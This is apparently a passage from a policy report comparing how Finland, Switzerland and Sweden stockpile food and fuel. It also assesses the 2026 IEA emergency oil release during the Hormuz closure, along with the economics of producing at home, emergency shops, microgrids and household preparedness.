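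*The Economist* made fun of Switzerland's coffee reserve, and the importers who objected to ending it had a financial interest because they were compensated for storing the coffee. But the psychological argument for keeping it is stronger than it looks. A government under pressure has to persuade people to hold out, and small comforts may help. If so, coffee slightly reduces the coercer's leverage, even though nobody would die without it. However, the money spent on the 20,200 tonnes in storage at the end of 2025 could have gone towards food that provides calories.

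#### What the system costs

Switzerland's reserves cost CHF 13 per resident in 2022, the latest official figure, down from CHF 43 in 1995. FONES attributes the drop mainly to smaller stocks of food and especially oil, a shorter list of goods, and low interest rates. During the Cold War, the stocks were meant to last twelve months.

The cost has since risen slightly, to CHF 137.2 million in 2025, or about CHF 15 for each of roughly nine million residents. About 90 percent of this went to the oil and food funds. The medicine fund cost CHF 2.3 million, about 25 centimes per resident, because a few tonnes of active substances take up little space and tie up little capital. These figures exclude the extra tax write-offs that companies receive on their stocks.

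Falling oil consumption reduced the income that paid for all of Finland's other stocks, but it had the opposite effect on Swiss finances. The required Swiss stocks of petrol and heating oil shrank along with demand, and companies that reduced their holdings had to repay earlier support. The petrol fund became so full that it stopped collecting its levy in 2024. A separate fund for each product avoids the Finnish problem, but it leaves no shared money for a danger that no industry has planned for.

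In 2023, Switzerland's Federal Council proposed increasing food stocks so that they could feed people at a reduced level for up to twelve months, until the next growing season. The affected industries considered a year without imports an excessive assumption. At the end of 2025, most food stocks were still required to cover three or four months.

### Sweden

Sweden no longer has the large state stores it once kept for crises and war, as the government acknowledged in its draft bill for new food reserves (Regeringen, *Beredskapslager i livsmedelskedjan*, 2026). Both Sweden and Switzerland reduced their stocks after the Cold War, because an invasion seemed unlikely and global trade seemed dependable. Switzerland kept its contracts, funds and inspectors, but Sweden, which joined the EU in 1995 and could buy food across the common market, gave up much more of its system.

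Oil was an exception. Like Finland and Switzerland, Sweden belongs to the International Energy Agency, which requires members that are net oil importers to hold reserves equal to 90 days of net imports. A 2012 act governs Sweden's oil stocks.

Sweden began to rebuild its total defence, in which the armed forces, authorities, companies and households all have wartime tasks, after a parliamentary decision in 2015, but food reserves came much later. The government has told the Swedish Board of Agriculture to establish stocks of grain and farm supplies between 2026 and 2028, according to *Etablering av beredskapslager för spannmål*, a presentation by the acting head of the unit responsible (Callisen, 2026). Together with wartime farm production, the stocks should provide 3,000 kilocalories per person per day. The board created the department in charge in September 2025 and was still hiring staff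 in January 2026, while the first tender was under way. Rebuilding the system takes longer than buying grain because most of the people who knew how to run the old one have gone.

Under the Swedish model, the state buys grain from a company, then pays the company to store it and rotate it through its business. The company can sell old grain as long as the full amount is always at the agreed place. According to Callisen, the state owns the grain because it needs an undisputed right to it in a sudden crisis. In the north, where there are few grain companies and little storage, the state may also have to handle the rotation.

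#### The 2026 act

Sweden's new food-reserve act, *Lag om beredskapslager av varor i livsmedelskedjan* (Svensk författningssamling, 2026), took effect on 1 July 2026 and lets the government decide what to store, how much and where. The government can open a reserve if Sweden is at war or in danger of war, or if an extraordinary event causes a food shortage or a serious risk of one. The draft bill's examples of such events include a natural disaster and a foreign war that disrupts trade, but not a supplier that stops deliveries to extract a concession. A cutoff that caused a shortage would still seem to qualify.

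The government may not use the stocks to influence market prices, which should make them less likely to displace private stocks. The act also protects the state's grain from creditors if a storage company goes bankrupt. But it imposes no automatic duty to refill a reserve after use. The government decides each time, which could leave Sweden exposed to a second cutoff.

Besides food that people need to survive, the act covers food "of decisive importance for the will to defend" the country. The Swedish Food Agency had suggested that the government consider coffee, tea and tinned meat for this reason. A similar argument kept coffee in Switzerland's reserves.

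Sweden's National Board of Trade warned that reserves could weaken the incentive to find other ways of dealing with shortages. The government replied that stockpiling was only a small part of its work on food supply, so the incentives remained good.

#### The first stocks

The Board of Agriculture started the grain reserves in Sweden's four northernmost counties, which depend entirely on food transported from the south. The region has short growing seasons, long distances and few farmers, according to the board's report *Mat i hela landet oavsett vad som händer*. It also matters to the defence of Sweden and NATO. The government planned to spend 575 million kronor (about $60 million) on the reserves in its 2026 budget, according to CBS News' *Sweden to set up emergency grain reserves in country's north*. The first reserves are now in place, according to Jordbruksaktuellt's *Beredskapslager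 på plats i norr*.

But the region has no mills to turn the grain into flour. The Food Agency is now buying movable ones, according to Dagens PS's *Beredskap*. It has invited bids for a mill that can produce fine baking flour and plans to buy four simpler wholegrain mills in spring 2027. The mills should eventually supply about half the population's energy and nutrition needs. Until they arrive, much of the grain would be hard to use if the roads south were closed. The Swiss avoid this problem by having mills hold the wheat.

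For faster relief, the Food Agency has signed framework agreements with five companies for freeze-dried meals, which it will store in the same four counties. The meals keep for up to 25 years, according to Dagens PS's *Nu ska vi lagra frystorkad mat i Norrland*, so they rarely need replacing.

Other spending goes through the civil-defence agency, Myndigheten för civilt försvar. The government has told it to spend up to 500 million kronor in 2026 on equipment to help municipalities and regions keep essential services running, according to Regeringen's *Uppdrag till Myndigheten för civilt försvar att anskaffa materiel* (2026). The food act allows stocks of medicines for farm animals but not for people.

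On 30 July 2026, the government adopted Sweden's first national strategy for supply preparedness. Mondaq's *Ny nationell strategi växlar upp Sveriges försörjningsberedskap* summarises its goals as keeping goods and services moving, making up for interruptions, and deciding who comes first when there isn't enough. Stocks are one of several measures under the second goal, alongside rules for public purchasing and help for companies to change what they produce. The strategy does not in itself create new general duties for companies, so its effect on them will depend largely on what authorities put into their contracts.

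### Comparing the figures

Finland's official cost of stockpiling in 2025, €4.53 per resident, is not directly comparable with Switzerland's CHF 13, because the Finnish figure excludes capital costs while the Swiss one includes the interest that the funds reimburse. Finland's full cost of €40.0 million comes to about €7 per resident. Even this may be too low, because the state's own money is tied up in the stocks. At a 4 percent return, the fund's €2 billion would earn €80 million a year, or about €14 per resident. That estimate is somewhat high, since part of the fund is shares in companies, which can pay dividends. The Finnish figure also leaves out what companies spend on their own preparations.

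Sweden's figures cover setting up reserves, so they can't be compared with a yearly running cost. The 575 million kronor for grain comes to about 54 kronor, or €5, per resident. Storage and rotation will then add costs every year.

The countries' food reserves can't be compared in months either. The Swiss plan for about 2,300 kilocalories per person per day and the Swedes for 3,000, so the same amount of grain would last about 30 percent longer by the Swiss standard. The Swedish target also counts wartime harvests, and Callisen gives no number of months. A target in months is also of little use for judging how a region would fare if it could not mill its grain or receive deliveries.

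The three countries also differ in how much outsiders can learn about their reserves. Switzerland publishes its holdings by product, including the gaps. A coercer can see that aviation fuel is short, but also that petrol and diesel would last more than four months, which may discourage a cutoff. Sweden's food act forbids people who work for storage companies to disclose information that matters for crisis management, total defence or national security, and a separate secrecy law covers officials. If the secrecy extends to the total holdings, the reserves will do less to deter a cutoff.

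| | Finland | Switzerland | Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | State owns the last-resort stocks; companies own the rest | Companies | State owns the new food stocks; companies store most of them |
| Food cover | Grain: at least six months under the 2018 target; nine months commonly quoted | Three to four months for most staples | 3,000 kilocalories a day, including wartime production; duration not stated |
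| Fuel cover | Five months of imported fuels under the 2018 target | 4.5 months of petrol, diesel and heating oil; three months required for aviation fuel | At least 90 days of net oil imports |
| Financing | Fee, now mainly on electricity | Levies on imports and first sales, with federal loan guarantees and tax relief | State budget for the food stocks |
| Cost per resident | €4.53 in 2025 without capital costs; about €7 with those in the accounts | CHF 13 in 2022; about CHF 15 in 2025 | About 54 kronor to set up the first grain stocks; no comparable yearly figure |

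## Did stockpiles work when they were used?

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran. Iran fired drones and missiles at ships and oil installations around the Gulf, insurers withdrew cover, and tankers almost stopped sailing through the Strait of Hormuz, the only way out of the Gulf by sea. About 20 million barrels of crude oil and refined products had passed through the strait each day, roughly a fifth of world consumption. Eleven days after the strikes began, members of the International Energy Agency (IEA) agreed to release 400 million barrels of emergency oil, more than twice as much as in any earlier crisis. No one had tested strategic reserves on this scale against an opponent deliberately holding back supply.

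### How much of the lost oil did the release replace?

Governments hesitated briefly. On 6 March the IEA's director, Fatih Birol, said he had no plans for a joint release because there was "plenty of oil in the market" and the problem was logistics, according to Argus Media's *IEA's Birol says no plans to release oil stocks yet* (2026). Stocks were indeed high, at 8.2 billion barrels worldwide in January, the most since early 2021, according to the March edition of the IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026). IEA governments owned about 1.2 billion of these for emergencies, and companies held another 600 million under legal obligation.

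The members eventually pledged 426 million barrels, 301 million of crude oil and 125 million of refined products such as diesel (IEA, 2026). About 28 million of these barrels came from extra production in Canada and Mexico rather than from storage. The United States pledged 172 million barrels, all crude, and Japan pledged 80 million. European countries mostly pledged refined products.

How many days of lost supply 400 million barrels could replace depends on how one measures the loss:

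| Measure of the loss | Million barrels a day | Days that 400 million barrels would cover |
|---|---|---|
| Everything that normally passed through Hormuz | 20 | 20 |
| Exports still missing in early April, after rerouting | 13 | 31 |
| Fall in world supply in March | 10.1 | 40 |
| Average fall in supply from March to September, compared with a year earlier | 8 | 50 |

Enerdata's *IEA member countries agree to release 400 mbl from oil stocks* (2026) gives 26 days because it counts only the crude that normally used the strait. By any of these measures, the release equaled less than two months of lost supply, and the disruption lasted much longer. By November the Gulf had lost 2.8 billion barrels of output, according to Shafaq News' *IEA* (2026), so the whole pledge would replace about a seventh of that.

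The oil also came out slowly. Members in Asia and Oceania could start at once, but those in Europe and the Americas planned to start at the end of March. By mid-May, members had released 164 million barrels, according to Daily Sabah's *Countries tapping into oil stocks at record pace*. Government stocks supplied 2.5 million barrels a day that month, 1.5 million in June and 750,000 in July, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *IEA*. Gulf producers were about 14 million barrels a day short in May, so these stocks replaced less than a fifth of the loss.

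Some of this slowness was deliberate. In July, Japan and Korea drew less from their reserves because they could buy crude more easily. But the pace also shows a weakness in measuring a reserve by days of cover. The 1.8 billion barrels in IEA emergency stocks could in theory have replaced a loss of 13 million barrels a day for 138 days. At May's rate of release, governments would have needed 480 days to empty their own 1.2 billion barrels. A country can therefore run short from the first week while most of its reserve is still in storage.

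### Too much crude, too little diesel

Crude oil must be refined before drivers and airlines can use it. By 12 March, attacks and blocked exports had shut more than 3 million barrels a day of refining capacity in the Gulf, and attacks on Russian refineries later reduced supplies further. Diesel and jet fuel became scarcer than crude. At the end of July, more than 100 million barrels of the pledge were still to come, but most of that was crude, which could do little to ease the shortage of refined fuels.

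The mismatch began long before the war. Crude makes up about three quarters of government stocks in OECD countries, and virtually all of those in the Americas. Europe is the only region where refined products are the majority, at about 60 percent. Storing crude is reasonable if refineries keep running and the government does not know which fuel it will need, but the 2026 closure cut off both crude and refineries.

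In November, IEA members scheduled another 71 million barrels for release by the end of February 2027, including 15 million of diesel, according to Business Standard's *World oil market is returning to surplus as Gulf exports recover* (2026). European diesel still cost 77 percent more than before the war, according to Financial Express' *How can the world face a 1.7 million bpd oil surplus* (2026). Crude prices were then only about 30 percent above their February average.

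Some fuels had almost no reserves. India normally bought more than 45 percent of the Gulf's exports of liquefied petroleum gas. Indian households burn the gas for cooking and heating, but the country had no substantial storage for it, and other countries' crude could not help those households.

### What happened to prices?

Crude oil prices rose steeply, fell and rose again. Apart from the figure for June, these are prices for physical North Sea oil:

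| Date in 2026 | Dollars a barrel |
|---|---|
| February average | 71 |
| 12 March, the day after the decision to release stocks | 92 |
| Mid-April | about 130 |
| 2 June (Brent futures) | just under 94 |
| End of July | 97 |
| Early October | 136 |
| Mid-November | about 93 |

Oil cost much more a month after the announcement than on the day after it, but the release may still have helped, because oil might have cost even more without it. American drivers paid at most $4.56 a gallon, less than the 2022 record of over $5, according to Scripps News, even though the world had lost far more oil this time.

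But several other things held prices down. By early April, Gulf producers had raised exports by pipeline and through ports outside the strait from under 4 million barrels a day to 7.2 million. In May, China imported 6 million fewer barrels of crude a day than in March, according to BNN Bloomberg's *IEA forecasts chance of critically low stockpiles before peak summer demand* (2026). Both changes were larger than the 2.5 million barrels a day that IEA governments were releasing. China could import less partly because it had its own stockpile, which at the start of the war equalled about 120 days of its net seaborne crude imports. So stockpiles as a whole may have done more to contain prices than the IEA release alone.

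The rest of the adjustment came from people using less oil, which was often painful. Petrochemical plants in Asia cut production and airlines cancelled flights. In the second quarter, the world consumed 4.9 million barrels a day less than a year earlier, according to the IEA's August report. The release probably spared consumers some hardship, but nobody can tell how much from prices alone.

Even a full reserve does little to keep prices down. In April, Finland had at least five months of fuel in storage and no shortage, but Finns were still paying more for fuel, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Finland has no shortage of fuels or grain* (2026). Finnish refiners buy crude at the international price, wherever it comes from.

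### Did the release weaken Iran's bargaining position?

A reserve weakens a coercer most when waiting hurts the coercer. At first, closing the strait seems to have harmed Iran very little. Between February and March, Iraq's crude production fell from 4.57 million barrels a day to 1.57 million and Saudi Arabia's from 10.4 million to 7.25 million, while Iran's slipped only from 3.68 million to 3.63 million, according to the IEA's April report. These figures don't measure sales, since some of the oil went into storage, but the closure was clearly hurting Iran's neighbours more than Iran.

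This changed after the United States announced a blockade of ships using Iranian ports in April. By June, Iran was producing 2.3 million barrels a day. The blockade made it harder for Iran to wait, which the reserve could not do. The reserve may have given the blockade more time to work by making it easier for the countries that needed the oil to wait.

Events since then do not suggest that Iran lost its leverage. An interim ceasefire in mid-June let ships through for a few weeks, but it broke down, and in early July the strait was effectively closed again. Later that month, Gulf exports had fallen from 20 million barrels a day to about 12 million. The conflict was still unresolved in November. If the stocks had made the first closure pointless, it would be hard to explain the second as coercion. But Iran was at war, and it may have wanted to retaliate or to keep enemy ships away, whatever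 the effect on oil buyers.

Oil traders seem to have paid more attention to the strait than to the stockpiles. Prices fell in June when traders expected a diplomatic settlement, and jumped to $105 on 23 July after fighting resumed. The IEA called the release a stopgap and said resuming shipping mattered most.

The emergency stocks covered part of the time it took exporters to find ways around the closure. In the autumn, some tankers switched off their tracking signals and crossed the Strait of Hormuz undetected. By October, Gulf exports had recovered to 18.4 million barrels a day, 26 percent below their prewar level, according to The National's *Oil market to return to surplus for first time* (2026). Companies and governments are building or considering pipelines that could carry another 7 million barrels a day past the strait, at a cost of about $40 billion. These routes reduce Iran's power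 over oil buyers for as long as they stay open.

The release probably softened prices and bought time. It may also have changed what Iran could demand, but that depends on what the two sides asked for in private and whether fuel prices made the American government more willing to settle. Prices and production figures cannot show either.

### The American reserve after nine months

The US Strategic Petroleum Reserve held about 415 million barrels at the end of February and 270.458 million on 27 November. The November level was virtually the same as in August 1982, when weekly records began and the government was still filling the reserve for the first time. Analysts expected it to fall to about 240 million as the United States delivered the rest of the oil it had pledged.

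Iran can follow this decline, which its state broadcaster covered in Press TV's *US strategic oil reserve sinks to lowest level since 1982* (2026). A visibly depleted reserve may encourage the next attempt at coercion if visible reserves act as a deterrent.

The government cannot use all of the remaining 270 million barrels, because every storage site must keep a minimum amount of oil inside to work properly. Operators get oil out of a salt cavern by pumping in water, which makes the oil float to the top. The water also dissolves some of the salt, so repeated withdrawals change the cavern's shape. In Texas Public Radio's *The U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve is low. Here's why you should care*, Samantha Gross of the Brookings Institution warned that pumping out too much oil can damage the caverns.

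Analysts disagree about where the minimum is, but many suspect that the reserve is at or near it. In a CNN story that Scripps News republished, the oil consultant Andy Lipow predicted that withdrawals would probably become much slower as the caverns emptied. If so, the reserve's remaining days of cover would be less useful than its earlier ones, because the oil could not come out fast enough in an emergency.

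#### Why refilling takes so long

Filling the reserve the first time took more than 30 years, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026). At the mid-November U.S. crude price of about $89 a barrel, replacing the 145 million barrels withdrawn since February would cost roughly $13 billion, and the government would be competing for oil with everyone else who had run down their stocks. By the end of May, government inventories across the OECD had reached their lowest level since December 1990, according to IFRF's *IEA June 2026 Oil market report* (2026). Governments can avoid worsening a shortage by waiting for lower prices before they refill, but they stay exposed in the meantime.

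In late August the White House announced a partnership that would give the US government a majority stake in 17 Venezuelan oil fields, and said this would help refill the reserve. Much of that oil is too heavy and sulphurous to suit the reserve's caverns. Energy Secretary Chris Wright later said the United States might swap it for lighter American crude. Some of the fields are so far from any pipeline that Francisco Monaldi of Rice University expects them to take 10 to 20 years to produce oil.

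Using less oil may be a better investment than stockpiling it. Electric vehicles in China already displace at least 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, according to an IEA estimate that Texas Public Radio cites. That adds up to about 410 million barrels between the start of the war and the end of November, slightly more than the IEA's members promised to release, and none of it has to be drawn from storage or replaced.

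### Earlier releases and ordinary price control

IEA members had acted together five times before, in 1991, 2005, 2011 and twice in 2022. *Rethinking Emergency Energy Policy* (Farmer, 1994), a study for the US Congressional Budget Office, explains why the first attempt went badly. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, but apart from a small test sale in September, the United States waited until January 1991 to sell emergency oil. In both sales it set the minimum price too high and could not sell all the oil it offered. The long indecision also made companies more uncertain, so they held on to their own stocks, which pushed prices up.

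The IEA said its plan would add 2.5 million barrels a day to world supply. But many countries counted reductions in consumption that had already happened or that high prices would have caused anyway. Farmer put the real addition at 1.5 million barrels a day at most. The 2026 pledge has a milder version of this problem, since it counts Canadian and Mexican production as part of a stock release.

The American sales were small, at about 17 million barrels in 1991 and 11 million after Hurricane Katrina in 2005. The second sale responded to a natural disaster, so it provides little evidence about coercion. The 2011 release came during Libya's civil war. In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, IEA members agreed to make 182.7 million barrels available. The IEA says government stocks played a major role in calming the market that year, but it organised the release, so it is not a neutral judge. Bob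 McNally, who runs the consultancy Rapidan Energy Group, thinks the United States released too much in 2022, because the war disrupted physical supply less than traders had feared.

McNally also complains that both American parties have sold oil from the reserve over the past decade or so to pay for things unrelated to emergencies. The reserve held more than 700 million barrels at the end of 2009 and was still close to full in 2016. By the time the Iran war began, at least 285 million barrels had gone, considerably more than the 172 million that the United States then pledged. Some of that oil was properly used to respond to the invasion of Ukraine. But selling reserves to fund the budget or please motorists leaves less oil for emergencies such as the closure of a strait.

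The opposing argument is that a release that lowers prices serves the reserve's purpose, because most people experience an oil shortage as high prices. When the United States had price controls, a shortage could leave petrol stations empty. Farmer observed that after the controls ended, a disruption was more likely to cause a sudden price rise. Congress accepted this point in the early 1990s and told presidents to treat a severe price increase as evidence of a shortage.

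Farmer's own rule seems more useful than arguing about motives. Under it, a government should release oil only if the oil would do more good now than in a later and possibly worse crisis. The 2022 release looks less wise by this standard after 2026, although nobody in 2022 could have known what was coming. Sweden bans the use of food reserves to influence market prices. A similar ban for oil would stop governments from selling it to please motorists, but would be awkward to apply, because releasing oil affects the price even when the only aim is to relieve a shortage.

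### Expired masks and missing jet fuel

Medical equipment deteriorates in storage, unlike crude oil, which keeps well underground. In March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, inspectors from the US health department interviewed administrators at 323 hospitals. Some had received unusable masks from federal or state stocks. Elastic bands had rotted, protective gear had expired in 2010, and one shipment included masks made for children. Officials also could not at first send out about 2,000 ventilators from the federal stockpile, because a maintenance contract had lapsed the year before.

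The American stockpile distributed about 85 million N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out fine particles, during the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The government never replaced most of them, which is partly why the stockpile was short of masks in 2020, when other countries wanted them too.

Finland opened its stores of protective equipment in March 2020 and tried to buy more. The first large delivery from China arrived in April, but laboratory tests found its masks unsuitable for hospitals. The head of the National Emergency Supply Agency resigned within days. The agency's staff had been buying in a frantic market, with little time to check sellers or samples. This is a strong reason to replace old stock when there is no crisis.

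Rotating stock through normal sales, as Swiss companies do, solves much of the ageing problem, but the stock can still be too small. When the Strait of Hormuz was closed in 2026, Switzerland's compulsory stocks of aviation fuel would last 72 days, short of the required 90, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*.

The jet fuel shortfall also dates back to the pandemic. Air traffic recovered faster than companies rebuilt their stocks, and the required stock level kept rising with demand. The shortfall mattered because most of the Gulf's jet fuel exports normally go to Europe, and in July, combined exports from Russia, the Middle East and Asia were down by the equivalent of about a third of world jet fuel trade.

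Andrea Studer, the director of Carbura, the Swiss oil industry's stockpiling organisation, was not worried. She said the stocks would last around three months if all imports stopped, and up to twelve months if imports fell by a quarter and the authorities managed the fuel carefully. The twelve-month estimate is reasonable, since 72 days of full supply would fill a 25 percent gap for more than nine months even without rationing. The three-month estimate is harder to reconcile with the official figure of 72 days, because airlines would have to use about a fifth less fuel than normal, or companies would need extra stocks beyond the compulsory ones.

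## How far can a country, a town or a household supply itself?

A stockpile eventually runs out, but home production can continue for as long as a cutoff lasts, provided the farm, factory or power station doesn't depend on something the coercer controls. Few meet that condition completely, and the usual statistics don't show how far the rest fall short.

### Growing food with imported supplies

The standard measure of a country's ability to feed itself is the self-sufficiency ratio:

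self-sufficiency ratio = production / (production + imports − exports)

Leaving aside changes in stocks, a country's self-sufficiency ratio is what it produces divided by what it uses. A country that grows 3 million tonnes of wheat, imports 0.5 million and exports 1 million uses 2.5 million, so its ratio is 120 percent. Statisticians can also calculate the ratio in calories or money, which may give a very different answer. A country that exports cheese and imports wheat will have a higher ratio in money than in calories.

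The ratio reflects where the wheat grew but not where the farmer's supplies came from. The seed may come from a foreign breeder. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser mostly from natural gas, and a handful of countries mine most of the world's phosphate and potash. Farmers need diesel to plough, spray and harvest, and fuel to dry the grain after a wet summer. A combine harvester may sit idle in August because one imported bearing is unavailable.

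Suppose a fertiliser cutoff reduces the example country's harvest by 40 percent, and a diesel shortage leaves a fifth of the fields unharvested. The harvest falls to 3 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1.44 million tonnes, or 58 percent of what the country uses. The country normally grows more than it uses, but now it is short of more than a million tonnes even after it stops all exports.

A fertiliser cutoff may barely affect that year's harvest if farmers have already spread what they need, so a coercer would do better to act just before they need it. Where farm animals eat much of the grain, as they do in many countries, farmers could also slaughter part of their herds to leave more grain for people.

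Finland stores fertiliser and animal feed as well as grain, according to Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness*. A tonne of fertiliser can add several tonnes to a harvest, so it may take up less space than the grain it produces, but it provides no food until that harvest comes in. Finland has good reason to store these supplies because it relies heavily on shipping through the Baltic (Hagelstam, 2025, *Security of supply and resilience in a changing security environment*).

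Home production also fails for reasons unrelated to foreign suppliers. *Ilmastonmuutos haastaa maa- ja metsätalouden huoltovarmuutta* (Huoltovarmuuskeskus, 2026), from Finland's National Emergency Supply Agency, warns that heavier rain and longer dry spells will damage Finnish crops and make harvesting harder. New farm pests have already spread faster than expected. A country that relied only on its own fields would avoid the risk of a cutoff in food imports, but a bad summer could leave it short of food.

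### When is it worth paying more to produce at home?

A country that makes something for €150 when it could import it for €100 loses €50 on every unit. It loses that money every year, including years when nobody threatens a cutoff. Economists therefore usually advise countries to specialise in what they produce relatively cheaply and buy the rest.

In the late 1970s, Arad and Hillman, in *Embargo Threat, Learning and Departure from Comparative Advantage*, worked out when the threat of an embargo justifies an exception. Their model has two periods. Imports are safe in the first, but an embargo may stop them in the second. Making the good at home in the first period costs more than importing it, but producers learn by doing, so it will be cheaper to make at home if the embargo comes. The country should keep adding to home production until:

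extra cost of one more home-made unit now = probability of an embargo × units needed in an embargo × reduction in the later cost per unit

This version treats a euro as equally valuable in good times and bad. Arad and Hillman weight each side by how much the government values extra income at the time.

If the country makes a million units at home for a year, it gives up €50 million. Suppose the experience lowers the later cost by €20 a unit, and the country would need 10 million units during a long embargo. It would then save €200 million in an embargo, so the year of production is worthwhile if the chance of an embargo is above 25 percent. But if the workers need five years to learn as much, the cost is €250 million, which would not be worthwhile even if an embargo were certain.

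Companies won't make this investment on their own, because they would lose money now and could expect no more than normal profits later. Arad and Hillman therefore recommend a production subsidy. They prefer it to a tariff because the government wants only to increase production. But if importing more makes an embargo more likely, a tariff is also useful.

They find that the expected future price of imports makes no difference to how much is produced at home, because the experience gained is useful only if there are no imports. They also find that a very cautious government may respond to more expensive imports by producing less at home, since the country is already poorer and the certain loss from home production does more harm.

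The model leaves out storage, so it applies best to goods that spoil or become obsolete. It also leaves out the time needed to build a factory. In the earlier bargaining example, each day of shortage cost the target €100 million. If a small working factory shortened the replacement time from 180 days to 150, it would reduce the coercer's leverage by €3 billion. That reduction could justify a subsidy that learning alone would not.

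Their example was whether Israel should build its next warplane or import it. Israel developed a fighter, the Lavi, and spent well over a billion dollars on it, much of it American aid. In August 1987 the cabinet cancelled the plane by a single vote, and Israel bought more American F-16s. The Lavi would have had an American engine, as did the Kfir, which Israel was already making. In 1977 the United States had used its control over the Kfir's engine to block a sale of the planes to Ecuador. An American embargo could therefore have stopped Israel's home-made planes too. The model leaves out this risk because it assumes that factories need only domestic labour. The Lavi's defenders say its engineers went on to strengthen other Israeli industries, which may be true, but that would not have secured Israel's supply of engines.

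### Emergency shops

A town can't grow and refine everything it uses, so local planning mostly aims to keep existing services open. Finland is building the TOIMIVA network of about 300 grocery shops and 120 fuel stations with backup power. Every customer should have an emergency grocery shop within 50 km, or 150 km in very sparsely populated areas, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Acquisition of pilot shops for the TOIMIVA network continues* (2025). The target distance for fuel is 150 to 250 km. A driver 250 km from a station would burn about 35 litres on the round trip.

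If every other shop in Finland closed, each of the 300 would have to serve nearly 19,000 people on average. The shops would presumably need to ration goods and receive constant deliveries, and generators cannot ensure either. When the agency described the plan in *World Economic Forum* (2024), it still had to work out how to protect payments, data connections and central warehouses, and how to keep the generators supplied with fuel.

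Azernews' *Finland creates network of food stores operating in crisis situations* (2025) reports that the agency pays for the generators, shop owners cover the other costs, and the full network should be ready by 2028. That November, the agency was still buying pilot shops in the Kymenlaakso region and said, more cautiously, that it would complete the network "in the coming years within the limits of its funding".

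A shop can lose its food even when it has electricity. Antena 3's *Pregătiri de urgență în UE* (2026) reports that in late October 2026 hackers took control of internet-connected refrigerators in dozens of supermarkets in seven EU countries, including Finland, and spoiled several tonnes of food by switching on the defrost mode. A similar attack had hit about 700 French supermarkets earlier that month, and the French authorities blamed hackers in Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Backup power would not have saved the food, because the refrigerators would have kept defrosting. An emergency shop therefore needs cooling that its staff can control by hand.

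A few weeks earlier, Finland had held TIETO26, an exercise on food supply for more than 180 organisations. The agency's announcement, *TIETO26-valmiusharjoitus testaa yritysten ja viranomaisten kykyä varmistaa elintarvikehuolto eskaloituvassa konfliktissa* (2026), acknowledged that critical food companies had scored below average in a comparison of cyber security across industries. In a 2025 survey of Finnish food services, most of them municipal, 76 percent had a written preparedness plan but 63 percent had never tested theirs, according to Huoltovarmuusorganisaatio (2026), the network of Finnish companies and authorities that plan for emergencies.

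### Local electricity

Without electricity, a town soon loses other services. Finnish waterworks have backup power for about 24 hours and then need more fuel, according to a presentation by the regional development company Prizztech (2025). Pharmacies usually have no backup power. The law requires them to stock about two weeks' worth of medicines, but customers may be unable to buy them during a power cut.

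Most backup generators burn liquid fuel, as the National Emergency Supply Agency (2025) notes in its guide to emergency power. If the same opponent can stop both electricity and fuel, a generator helps only until its stored fuel runs out.

A microgrid is a local network of power sources and users that can disconnect from the main grid and run alone. Once disconnected, it must match supply to demand from moment to moment, so it needs a battery or generator that can respond quickly and a controller that can switch off less important users. It must also be able to restart without outside power if it shuts down.

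The Blue Lake Rancheria, a small Native American community in northern California, built a microgrid with solar panels, a battery and backup generators. In October 2019, the electricity company PG&E cut off most of the surrounding county for about a day to keep its power lines from starting wildfires. The microgrid kept the community's hotel, fuel station and shop open. By the community's estimate, these served about 10,000 people, some of whom relied on electrical medical equipment.

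PG&E cut the power deliberately, so the outage resembles coercion more closely than a storm does. But PG&E made no demand, and everyone expected the power to return. One day is also little evidence of how the system would manage for three months. A Finnish town would get very little solar power in January, though it might burn wood or peat instead. Finland already stockpiles energy peat, a domestic fuel that the agency admits is hard to reconcile with its environmental aims.

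Small local systems have another advantage in war. Finnish planners have learned from Russia's attacks on Ukrainian power stations to spread out critical services, because destroying a small unit does less damage than destroying a large one, according to Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Ukrainan opit Suomen huoltovarmuudelle* (2026). The report also emphasises fast repairs and having enough staff, so a town with several small generators still needs people who can repair them.

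### Three days at home

Most European advice is now to keep three days of household supplies. 72 tuntia, a campaign run by Finnish authorities and voluntary organisations, tells people to keep at least that much food, water and medicine. A new version of its advice is planned for February 2027. Portugal also recommends 72 hours of supplies, mainly for storms and floods, according to The Portugal News (2026). Enikos.gr's *Κομισιόν* (2026) reports that the European Commission issued non-binding guidelines with the same figure on 3 November.

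The Commission chose three days because rescuers can't reach everyone at once and should be able to start with the people who most need help. San Mateo County in California tells residents to prepare for up to a week, because supplies may not reach everyone within 72 hours of a large earthquake (*Why One Week Instead of 72-Hour Preparedness*). Finland's pharmacists' association advises people to keep one to two weeks of their regular medicines if they can (Apteekkariliitto, 2026).

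Ireland's government booklet, by contrast, does not specify how many days of supplies to keep. An early version recommended three days, but testing of the campaign raised the fear that people would think the government was preparing for danger and would panic, according to Origo's *Áramszünet, árvíz, háború* (2026). Leaving out the number avoids alarming people, but it makes the advice harder to follow because they can't tell when they have bought enough.

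Three days of supplies would barely affect a coercer's calculations directly. In the bargaining example with a replacement time of 180 days, they would reduce leverage from €18 billion to €17.7 billion. Their main benefit is probably to reduce panic buying at the start, which can use up a much larger reserve early. Three calm days also give officials time to organise rationing.

#### How many people are prepared?

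In October 2025, a representative survey of 1,011 Finnish adults found that 89 percent thought household preparedness was an important part of security of supply. Only about half of households were very or fairly well prepared, according to Huoltovarmuuskeskus' *Kriisitilanteessa suomalaiset tukeutuvat ohjeisiin, tietoon ja läheisten tukeen* (2026). About two thirds of respondents thought they knew what to do in a power cut, but fewer than half knew what to do if data networks failed.

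In Lithuania, which has promoted three-day supplies for years, 70 percent of respondents to a Red Cross survey in late summer said they were at least partly prepared, Origo reported. Only 3 percent had a detailed family emergency plan. The Lithuanian and Finnish surveys used different questions, so they don't show that Lithuanians are better prepared than Finns. Both also rely on people's own judgement, and someone who is "partly prepared" may have stored food but no water.

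The Finnish respondents gave lack of money, knowledge and storage space, and unclear advice, as reasons for not preparing. A family that runs out of money before payday can't put aside three days of food, even if a leaflet advises it. Many such families also live in small flats and have no car to reach an emergency shop 50 km away. If a government wants them to hold out during a cutoff, it will have to give them supplies or plan to reach them first.

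### What still has to come from outside

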